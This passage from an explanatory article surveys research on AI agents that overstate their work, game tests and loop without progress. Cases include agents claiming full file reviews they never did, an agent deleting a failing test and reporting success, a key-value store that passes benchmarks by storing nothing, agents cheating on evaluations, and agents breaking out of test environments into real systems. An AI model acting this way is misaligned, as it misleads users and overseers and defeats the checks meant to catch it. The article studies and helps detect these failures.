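| Best judge, with the whole trace and the task's full specification | 0.63 |
| Word-frequency classifiers, on tasks absent from their training data | 0.83–0.85 |
| Word-frequency classifiers, trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse | 0.67–0.70 |

The result in the last row limits where a company could use such a classifier, because the words that accompany a false success at an airline only partly overlap with those at a shop. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 labelled honest failures from the new domain raised the better classifier's score to 0.83, but a company would first have to find and label those examples.

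Advani attributes the judges' poor results to their trust in confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored failed runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than failed runs that admitted failure. The wording clearly influenced them, but it cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, removing the closing message should have helped a great deal. Without that message, the best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64, and another got slightly worse.

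The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all much weaker than today's best models, which may matter as well. They also saw only the text of the run and could not look up the records themselves.

The classifiers may have done well partly by finding the phrases that defined the labels, because every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while a genuine success need not. Advani tested this by removing the classifier's 30 most informative words and phrases, and its AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. But in that test, the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks usually fail.

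On AppWorld the gap is even larger, with an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier and 0.54 for the best judge. But the comparison is misleading because every run in it failed, and the two groups compared were agents that falsely claimed success and agents that admitted failure. A perfect judge, asked whether each agent completed its task, would answer "no" every time and give all the runs similar scores, so its AUROC would be near 0.5. The result shows that agents that admit failure make different calls from agents that don't, but not that judges are bad at recognising failure.

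### Using a detector to choose which runs to review

The paper recommends the classifier for triage, meaning that it picks the most suspicious runs and an employee reviews them. Suppose an agent finishes 1,000 runs, 70 of which are false successes. At the detection rates in the paper, the company would get these results:

| Runs flagged | False successes caught | False alarms | False successes missed |
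|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 |

An employee who reviews 100 runs flagged by the classifier would find 50 false successes, compared with about seven in 100 randomly chosen runs. The classifier is less suited to acting alone, because software that automatically reversed all 100 flagged runs would undo 50 good ones.

The paper also reports that the classifier catches 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. But the two percentages come from test sets with very different mixes of runs. The mix follows from the published figures, using precision (the share of flags that are correct) and *recall* (the share of false successes that the detector flags):

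share of false successes in the test set = precision × flag rate ÷ recall

This gives about 7% for the classifier (50% × 10% ÷ 72%) and about 45% for the judge (58% × 10% ÷ 13%). This agrees with the paper's description of the judges' test set, which had about 95 false successes and 105 genuine ones.

The judge therefore faced a limit on the share of false successes it could catch, and the classifier did not. If 45% of runs are false successes, a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 10 ÷ 45 of them, or about 22%. If 7% of runs are false successes, the same judge could catch them all.

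The judge flagged 13% of the false successes and, by the same arithmetic, about 8% of the genuine ones. At those rates, it would flag about 9 false successes and 70 genuine ones in the example's 1,000 runs, or roughly 80 in total. If its threshold were lowered to reach 100 flags, it would catch about 11 false successes, compared with the classifier's 50. The classifier would still catch about 4.5 times as many, rather than the 5.5 times that the published percentages suggest. This estimate is rough because the judge's 58% precision comes from only about 20 flagged runs.

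The gap in AUROC doesn't have this problem, because AUROC always compares one false success with one genuine success, however many of each the test set contains. On the runs the judges rated, the classifier's AUROC was 0.83, about the same as elsewhere.

### Newer judges that can search the trace

A judge is more likely to catch a false report when the trace contradicts it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected reports that agents gave developers in real programming sessions. In one, an agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the health check listed an older version, and the new one had not started. A judge could have caught the mistake by checking the version number.

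The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with the trace that preceded it. When they only asked the model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built FaithDetector, a more guided version that checks each claim for typical problems, such as a misread result, work credited to the wrong item, overstated success or an unproven explanation. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

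These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, but the task is different. The annotators decided which claims were unfaithful by reading the same traces, and the scores exclude claims that the traces could not settle. FaithDetector's score therefore measures how well a current model finds contradictions in a trace, not whether it would notice that a refund never reached the database when nothing in the trace reveals this. Nobody has run the two sets of judges on the same cases, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better model from that of better evidence.

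Of the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues annotated, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in only about 2% of 8,600 sessions, some of them from the same public collection. The figures differ mostly because Yang and colleagues count any claim that goes beyond the evidence, however small, while Zhang's figure covers only severe cases. In one of these, an agent that had to convert a set of software tests deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick.

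Even a minor false claim can take time to sort out. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Dealing with each problem took an average of 4.3 further turns from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

A program can check some reports without a judge interpreting the trace. If an agent says it read every file in a folder, the program can look for each file's contents in the agent's tool results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench on this idea in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

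The benchmark has five review jobs: planning a software team's next block of work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing a description of computer infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files for a job fit into the memory of every model tested, so no agent had to skip files for lack of space. The prompt asked the agent to report the scope of its review.

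Each run went through these steps:

1. The agent reviewed the files and wrote its report. It could start *subagents*, further agents that each take on part of the job.
2. A program listed the lines that appear in only one file. If at least one of a file's unique lines showed up in a tool result, including a subagent's, the file counted as touched.
3. An LLM judge received the report and the list of untouched files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed to have read everything.
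4. A second judge checked whether the report mentioned the defects that the researchers had planted in the files.

The judge in step 3 had an easier job than Advani's judges, because the program had already established what the agent did.

The researchers tested 12 models, 11 of them in 100 runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, so it contributed only 40. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, apart from rounding:

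| Model | Touched every file | Skipped files and admitted it | Skipped files and did not mention it | Skipped files and claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

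Agents skipped at least one file in about two-thirds of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either said the review was complete or did not mention the skipped files. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for the small model GPT-5.6 Luna. The test did not include the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 generation.

Grok-4.6 seldom made a false statement, but in more than half of its runs it did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything. Most of Grok's misleading reports contain no false statements, so a detector that searches for them would miss those reports.

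These rates apply to demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they made the collections larger and spread the evidence for each defect across connected files. They also designed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or Anthropic's models generally.

### Missed defects

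The planted defects show what a user loses by trusting the report:

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed more because they had not read everything. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but a user who reads "I did not review the payments folder" knows to have somebody look there.

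A run counted as touching every file if the agent read at least one line of each. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent read less than half of the unique lines.

The researchers also tested whether dividing the reading among subagents would help. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited it in the other half. Agents with subagents touched every file more often, and false claims of a full review became less common overall. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This share was higher than without subagents for the Claude models, and near 100% with or without them for the GPT models.

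One possible reason is that the main agent often has only the information its subagents report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which says that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment did not test this explanation.

A company that uses agents for reviews could run the coverage program itself. The program needs only the list of files and the trace, both of which exist in a live run, whereas a state check needs the right answer. The company could attach the list of untouched files to every report, or make the agent read those files before it finishes. This would catch files the agent skipped, but not files it read carelessly.

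### Why agents claim too much

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion. If a person or program grades an attempt from its summary alone, a report that admits a gap may get a lower grade than one that hides it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. The benchmark did not test any training method, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

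If the hypothesis is right, mistakes in agents' reports should overstate success more often than they understate it. A small result from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, fits this. Nine of the agents' final reports conflicted with the trace or the delivered files, and all nine had claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records, though with so few reports, a true error rate of up to about 13% among such admissions would still be consistent with the result. Even so, a company with little time for review would do better to use it checking reports that claim success.

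The latest models still sometimes leave out bad news. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

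Tests may also understate how often this happens in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a test may report its work more carefully than it does for a customer.

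## Coding agents that pass the tests and miss the purpose

A coding agent can truthfully report that its program passes every test, even though the program is useless. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described one case in a conference talk, which Lorica (2026) recounts in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name (the key) and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed the tests, but it no longer stored data.

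### A database that stores nothing

The benchmark had to save many values and read them back. It generated them from a *seed*, a starting number from which a formula always produces the same values. The agent's program kept the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it. In simplified form, the trick works like this:

```
make_value(seed, key):
    return formula(seed, key)      # same inputs, same result

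benchmark(store):
    for key in 1 to 1,000,000:
        store.put(key, make_value(42, key))
    for key in 1 to 1,000,000:
        check that store.get(key) == make_value(42, key)

ordinary store:
    put(key, value):   table[key] = value
    get(key):          return table[key]

fast store:
    put(key, value):   do nothing
    get(key):          return make_value(42, key)
```

Both stores pass every check. The speed measurement is also accurate, because the fast store really does finish sooner. It just does less work. Now suppose the online shop starts using it:

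```
store.put("order 1017", "boots, charged twice")
store.get("order 1017")
```

The ordinary store returns the note about the boots, but the fast store loses the note and returns whatever the formula gives for "order 1017", and neither call raises an error.

### Three gaps behind a passing test

Stoica and his colleagues use the store as their main example in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, by Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). They describe software development as a loop in which a developer or an agent keeps revising a program *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

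*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

*R* stands for the stated requirements. *M* is the environment model (not a language model), meaning the conditions that the tests assume, such as typical data and workloads. The formula leaves out the two things that matter to the user: the intent *I*, which is what the people responsible want, and the real world *W*, where the program will run. A good program satisfies *I* in *W*, but the evaluator can only test it against *R* under *M*.

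| Gap | What it separates | In the key-value store | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | Intent and stated requirements | No requirement to keep whatever values clients supply | An optimiser had to balance the load across a model's "experts", or specialised parts, and did so by sending some of them no work |
| Model gap | The real world and the assumed conditions | The benchmark's values followed a formula, and users' values do not | A test replaces an outside service with a stand-in that ignores the real service's rate limits |
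| Evaluation gap | The stated requirements and what the evaluator enforces under the assumed conditions | Not needed to explain the failure | In SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed the developers' own tests |

The missing requirement is easy to see in hindsight, but Krentsel and colleagues remark that few people would think to write down that a store must store things, and that they didn't either. An experienced engineer would probably have rejected the fast version whatever its score.

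They define *reward hacking* as a false acceptance that arises because a search for better results favours a program that benefits from a requirement gap or a model gap. For example, it is reward hacking if an agent removes a program's locks (which stop two processes from changing the same data at once) to make it faster, and the tests lack the workload that would expose the damage. An ordinary bug that the tests miss does not count.

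### Why closing one gap leaves another open

Suppose the team fixes only the benchmark, so that it uses unpredictable values. The fast store now fails, because no formula gives the right answers. But the requirements still don't mention keeping data. The agent could build a store that holds all the values in working memory, which would pass the new benchmark but lose everything when the server restarts.

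Suppose the team instead corrects only the requirements, adding that the store must return any value a client supplies. The old benchmark still supplies only values that follow the formula, so the fast store returns them all correctly. The team could even prove mathematically that the program meets the new requirement under the benchmark's conditions. A sound proof would close the evaluation gap, but it couldn't show that those conditions match the real world.

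Even with both repairs, a weak evaluator could pass a bad program. If it checked only the length of each returned value, a store that returned random filler of the right length would pass.

Krentsel and colleagues would therefore change both the requirement and the benchmark. They would also consider a monitor that compares returned values with the originals while the store is in use, and would release the new version to a small group of users first. They don't expect the requirement and model gaps ever to close completely for software in a changing world. A narrow task can be an exception. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs, so a test can cover all of them and certify the circuit's sums, though not its speed or power consumption.

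They also doubt that more automated reviewers would solve the problem, since a second agent given the same requirements and tests would start from the same assumptions. This argument is strongest for requirements specific to one company. But that a database should keep its data is general knowledge that any current model has, and a reviewer who reads the fast store's code can see that `put` ignores its input. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an LLM judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Hidden tests for the key-value store would not help if they drew their values from the same formula.

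*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes using GPT-5 as a judge in a closely related task, where models try to make existing code faster. Models sometimes faked a speedup by removing features or fitting the code to the tests. So after a patch passes, GPT-5 receives the tests, the patch, an expert's solution and a list of criteria. It judges several times whether the speedup is genuine, and the majority verdict decides.

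### Patches that pass and remain insecure

Functional tests often don't check whether code is secure. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running the small, old model GPT-4o-mini. In some tasks the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in others they had to repair a known vulnerability in real software. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output.

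Each result went through up to four checks. The first two tested whether the code parsed and whether it passed the available functional tests. The third was a security scanner, and the fourth was a risk score that rose when, for example, text from a user could reach a dangerous command. In 252 cases, the code passed the first two checks but raised a security warning. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had made a relevant but incomplete repair. The other 82 were false alarms.

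| Category | Confirmed cases | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | The necessary protection is missing | The agent adds a length check but leaves the dangerous command in place |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | The repair adds a new vulnerability | The agent writes a secret key directly into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | The agent adds a protection that an attacker can get around | The agent restricts access to one folder by comparing text, which a cleverly written file path can evade |

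In the example of an omission, a program built an operating-system command from a user's input. An attacker could add a second command to the input, and the program would run both. The agent renamed some variables and limited the input's length, but the program still ran the attacker's command. The tests all passed because they used only harmless inputs. The task had asked the agent to fix this vulnerability, so the failure is mainly an evaluation gap. A secret key in the code may instead be a requirement gap, if nobody thought to prohibit it.

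Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, often including a reviewer. In 87 of their 115 confirmed failures, the problem got past a review stage. In one case, the planner left out a restriction on which files a user could open, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the features worked. Like Wu's audit, the sample excludes problems that a reviewer caught and had repaired.

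The 170 cases also don't give a failure rate for agents. They are better evidence of how insecure code passes tests than of how often it does, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular failures and reviewed only code that the automatic checks had flagged.

### Misreading the task or exploiting the test

Behaviour like the key-value store's has an older name, *specification gaming*, which DeepMind researchers used as the title of a 2020 blog post. A system games its specification when it meets the literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the dust it collects can dump dirt on the floor and sweep it up again. The term applies whether or not the robot has anything like an intention, and Krentsel and colleagues also say that reward hacking requires neither deception nor intent. NIST,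 the US standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation by its effect, which is that the score no longer measures what the evaluation was meant to measure.

The cause still matters for preventing a repeat. Clearer instructions may be enough if the agent misread the task, but they may not stop an agent that understood the task and exploited the test anyway.

Two incidents from 2026 evaluations of hacking skills illustrate the difference. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face called this "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" in its analysis. In the other incident, which Krentsel and colleagues also discuss, Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations in three of 141,006 runs. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. They treated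 the real systems as part of the exercise, which looks more like a misreading, although they continued despite evidence that the systems were real.

The key-value store is harder to classify. An agent told to raise a benchmark score might take the benchmark to be the whole job. Several kinds of evidence would help:

| Evidence | Suggests a misreading | Suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning before the change | It treats the benchmark's values as the only data the store will hold | It notes that users would lose data, then makes the change |
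| The final report | It explains that the store recalculates its values | It presents the result as an ordinary speed improvement |
| A rerun with the missing requirement stated | The shortcut disappears | The shortcut returns, perhaps in a less obvious form |
| A rerun in which the shortcut brings no gain | The same misunderstanding appears | The shortcut disappears |

The first kind of evidence can be conclusive when it exists. In the real coding sessions Zhang studied, some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in a hacking exercise and then carried them out.

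A trace without such reasoning is much weaker evidence. Those exercises came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. All five models tested tried to cheat. According to the institute's report, which CyberScoop quotes, they often did not reason about it in writing and did not reliably admit it when asked. Written reasoning can also be ambiguous. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

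Reruns avoid the need to interpret what the agent wrote, but their instructions need careful wording. *Steering RL Training* warns that an experiment with deliberately wrong tests can cause "instruction confusion", where the model doesn't know whether to follow the tests or solve the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a cleaner approach. It plants shortcuts in coding tasks, detects their use automatically, and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. If agents still take a shortcut after an explicit warning, they probably didn't misread the instructions.

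A large experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes close to such a test. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Some may have taken that statement as permission, but it is harder to explain that way why most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Nearly all copied it when it was labelled "accepted". The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A shared log of rejected solutions may therefore spread the shortcut a team meant to stop.

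### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the results of its own safety tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news report by Faisal (2026).

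| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

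Gray Swan counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This wrong-but-successful action could result from carelessness as well as exploitation, so the rates measure harmful shortcuts in general rather than deliberate deception.

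As with the ThinkingBox averages, these rates can hide failures that cluster in a few tasks. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a cheating rate of only 4%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Users complain more often about problems other than reward hacking. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Reward hacking appears in 6.0% of them and tampering with tests in 1.2%, compared with 43.4% for overeagerness. The reports are unverified and include only what users noticed. A user whose agent deletes the wrong folder will usually find out quickly, but a shortcut that passes every test may go unreported until someone needs the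 missing data.

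## Detecting an agent that repeats itself without progress

In one simulated task in CodeGym, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found an unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited. The agent's first search returned the server at row 3, column 0. After some other work, the agent ran the same search twice more and got the same server both times because it had never marked that server as visited. All three searches succeeded, so there was no error signal, but the last two returned no new information.

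Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use this run to illustrate a *loop*, a repeated action that returns the same result. Let *a*_t be the tool call at step *t* and *o*_t its result. A function κ normalises the call, so that differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't matter. Each step then has a signature:

*x*_t = (κ(*a*_t), *o*_t)

Step *t* is a repeat if *x*_t equals the signature of any earlier step, and a run loops if it contains at least one repeat. Applied to the server search, the definition gives:

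| Call | Result | Same call and result earlier? | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | Row 3, column 0 | No | No |
| The same search, after other work | Row 3, column 0 | Yes | Yes |
| The same search | Row 3, column 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mark row 3, column 0 as visited | – | No | No |

If the agent searched again after marking the server, the result would be different and the step would not count. The coding platform OpenHands has a stricter rule that would miss this run, because it flags an agent only after the same call has returned the same result four times in a row.

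The agent used Qwen3-8B, a small model. It looped in 29.0% of 300 tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness replaced older messages with a summary to save space. In a separate test, the chance that the model would immediately repeat its latest call rose from 3.3% to 48.8% when the record of that call was deleted. But missing history is only part of the cause, because in 25.2% of the summarised runs the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

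Runs that loop fail more often, but some still succeed. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the runs that looped and 68% of those that did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%, so about half of its looping runs still succeeded. Hard tasks take longer, which gives an agent more chances both to loop and to fail, so we cannot tell from these gaps how many failures the loops caused.

### Training an agent on its own loops

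DeLoop is also a training method. It searches the agent's own runs for repeats and turns each one into a pair of examples. The repeated call is the bad example, and the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call is the good one. In the server run, the bad example is the second search and the good one is marking the server. The training teaches the model to prefer the good action in the situation just before the repeat, mainly by making the bad action much less likely rather than the good one more likely. The method needs no answer key, reward or LLM judge, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

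| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

The smallest model solved about as many tasks as before in a third of the steps, while the two larger ones also solved about seven percentage points more of the tasks.

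Training reduced loops partly by making the agent finish sooner, since shorter runs have fewer chances to loop. Chen and colleagues put Qwen3-8B back into 250 situations in which an agent had looped. After training, it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of them, up from 3.6%, but it chose the recorded way out of the loop no more often than before. But among runs of 6 to 10 steps, the share with a loop fell from 33.2% to 13.1%, so the training did more than shorten the runs.

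An agent can also have a low loop rate because it gives up early. With a higher learning rate, the same method cut loops to 0.7% of runs, but the agent stopped after 1.6 steps on average and solved only 19.3% of the tasks. A developer who trains against loops therefore also has to measure the share of tasks solved.

### A run as a path through states

*TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through states of the environment, such as the agent's position on a grid. A *cycle* is a stretch of the path that returns to its starting state without visiting any state twice on the way. A single action that leaves the state unchanged is also a cycle. A cycle counts as a loop only if it comes directly after an identical one, with the same states and actions. The first pass doesn't count, because the agent may have learned something from it.

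If a cycle runs from step *i* to step *j*, it contains *j* − *i* actions. The *loop ratio* adds these up over all the cycles that count as loops:

loop ratio = Σ(*j* − *i*) ÷ total number of actions

Suppose an agent makes five moves on a grid, each to a new square, and then tries five times to walk through the same wall. Each attempt leaves it where it was, so each is a cycle of one action. The first cycle isn't counted but the other four are, so the loop ratio is 4 out of 10 actions, or 40%.

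The ratio is easier to trust for single actions that change nothing than for longer cycles. Suppose the agent steps back and forth between two squares four times, making eight moves. The first round trip doesn't count as a loop, so six of the eight moves, or 75%, should count. The printed formula counts ten loop actions, because it also includes the overlapping cycles that start from the second square. In the printed pseudocode, each overlapping cycle overwrites the one before it, so the program never finds two matching cycles in a row and counts none.

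*TIDE* measured the ratio in five environments, including household tasks, online shopping and a grid game in which the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 never exceeded 0.2%, while Mistral-7B reached 63.3% in the lake game. According to the paper, larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but in its own results the ratio in the lake game was 32.0% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 37.7% for the 30-billion-parameter one.

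Many runs can contain a loop even when the loop ratio is near zero. If every run had 50 steps and one of them was a repeat, the loop ratio would be at most 2%, but DeLoop would count every run as looping. By DeLoop's measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of the CodeGym tasks even with its full history. The loop rate is more useful for finding runs to inspect, while the loop ratio is more useful for estimating how much work the agent wasted.

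### Repeated calls with similar content

Both definitions rely on exact matches, at least when the results are text. An agent that searches for "Apple share price" and then for "current price of Apple stock" has made two different calls, even if it learns nothing from the second. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, November 2025) tries to catch this kind of repetition by comparing content.

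In one study, a stock-market assistant used a supervisor to direct a search agent and a stock agent. The assistant received each of 525 questions under three sets of standing instructions, which produced 1,575 traces. Of these, 57 contained a "bad cycle", meaning that the agent either reached the framework's step limit or kept regenerating information it already had.

The call-stack method lists a run's operations in chronological order, counts how often each sequence of operations appears, and flags the run if one sequence is unusually frequent. The similarity method turns the output of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags the run if related steps have nearly the same output. The hybrid method runs the call-stack method first, then saves computation by using the similarity comparison only to confirm the runs that the first method flagged.

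| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bad cycles caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call stack | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 50 of 57 | About 115 |
| Similarity | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 52 of 57 | 267 |
| Hybrid | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 49 of 57 | About 30 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is low if either is low. The paper's abstract compares the hybrid's 0.72 with a "structural" score of 0.08. The 0.08 comes from a fourth method, which counts how often one operation leads to another in a graph of the run. The call-stack method also uses structure, and its 0.45 is the fairer comparison.

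Similarity alone gave many false alarms because of the share prices. The daily prices of two companies are long lists of numbers in the same format, and the method scored them as nearly identical even when the prices differed substantially, so an agent that looked up both companies to compare them seemed to be repeating itself. The hybrid still raised about three false alarms for every five bad cycles it detected. Its reported scores may also be too high, because George and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the same traces they used to report the results, all of which came from one application.

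### Loops that nothing in the code has to stop

A developer can look for one kind of loop before running the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an *infinite agentic loop* as a path in the program that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, looks for these loops in source code. It translates programs written for eight agent frameworks into a common form, maps which steps can lead back to earlier ones, and checks whether a limit covers each path that returns to a costly operation, such as a model call.

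One of their examples comes from the open-source project Bisheng. In simplified form, its code does this:

```
while finish_reason is empty or "tool_calls":
    reply = model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call is a web search:
            add reply and search to messages
        else:
            break        # leaves only the inner loop
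```

The program runs until the model stops calling web search. Each round makes the message history longer, so the next model call costs more. The model will usually stop eventually, but nothing in this code forces it to, because the `break` ends only the inner loop.

IAL-Scan reported 74 such problems in 6,549 repositories of agent code. The researchers reviewed them by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. Precision does not account for loops the tool missed, so at least 47 projects are affected.

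Popular frameworks already offer limits on steps or turns. Hou and colleagues explain that developers sometimes leave them out, set them so high that they have no effect, or put them around a part of the program that does not contain the loop. IAL-Scan can find these mistakes, but by design it ignores a lack of progress that is not visible in the code. The server agent's program was bounded by a limit of 30 rounds, but the agent could still spend many of them on the same search.

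### Telling the agent that it is looping

When a detector finds a loop during a run, the simplest response is to tell the agent. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026, *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*) built ToolPulse, a program that watches a coding agent and adds a message when it detects a suspicious pattern. They ran agents on 90 bug-fixing tasks with each of three models, once without messages and once with each of four kinds of message, for 1,350 runs in total.

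Some of the patterns involve repetition. For the last two in this table, an LLM judge decided whether each alert was justified and whether the behaviour then stopped:

| Pattern | Alerts | Judged unjustified | Behaviour stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 164 | Not judged | After 80 of 164 |
| The same sequence of kinds of action, three times in a row | 48 | 19 | After 19 of 29 justified alerts |
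| Three similar stretches of work in a row | 1,841 | 700 | After 715 of 1,134 justified alerts |

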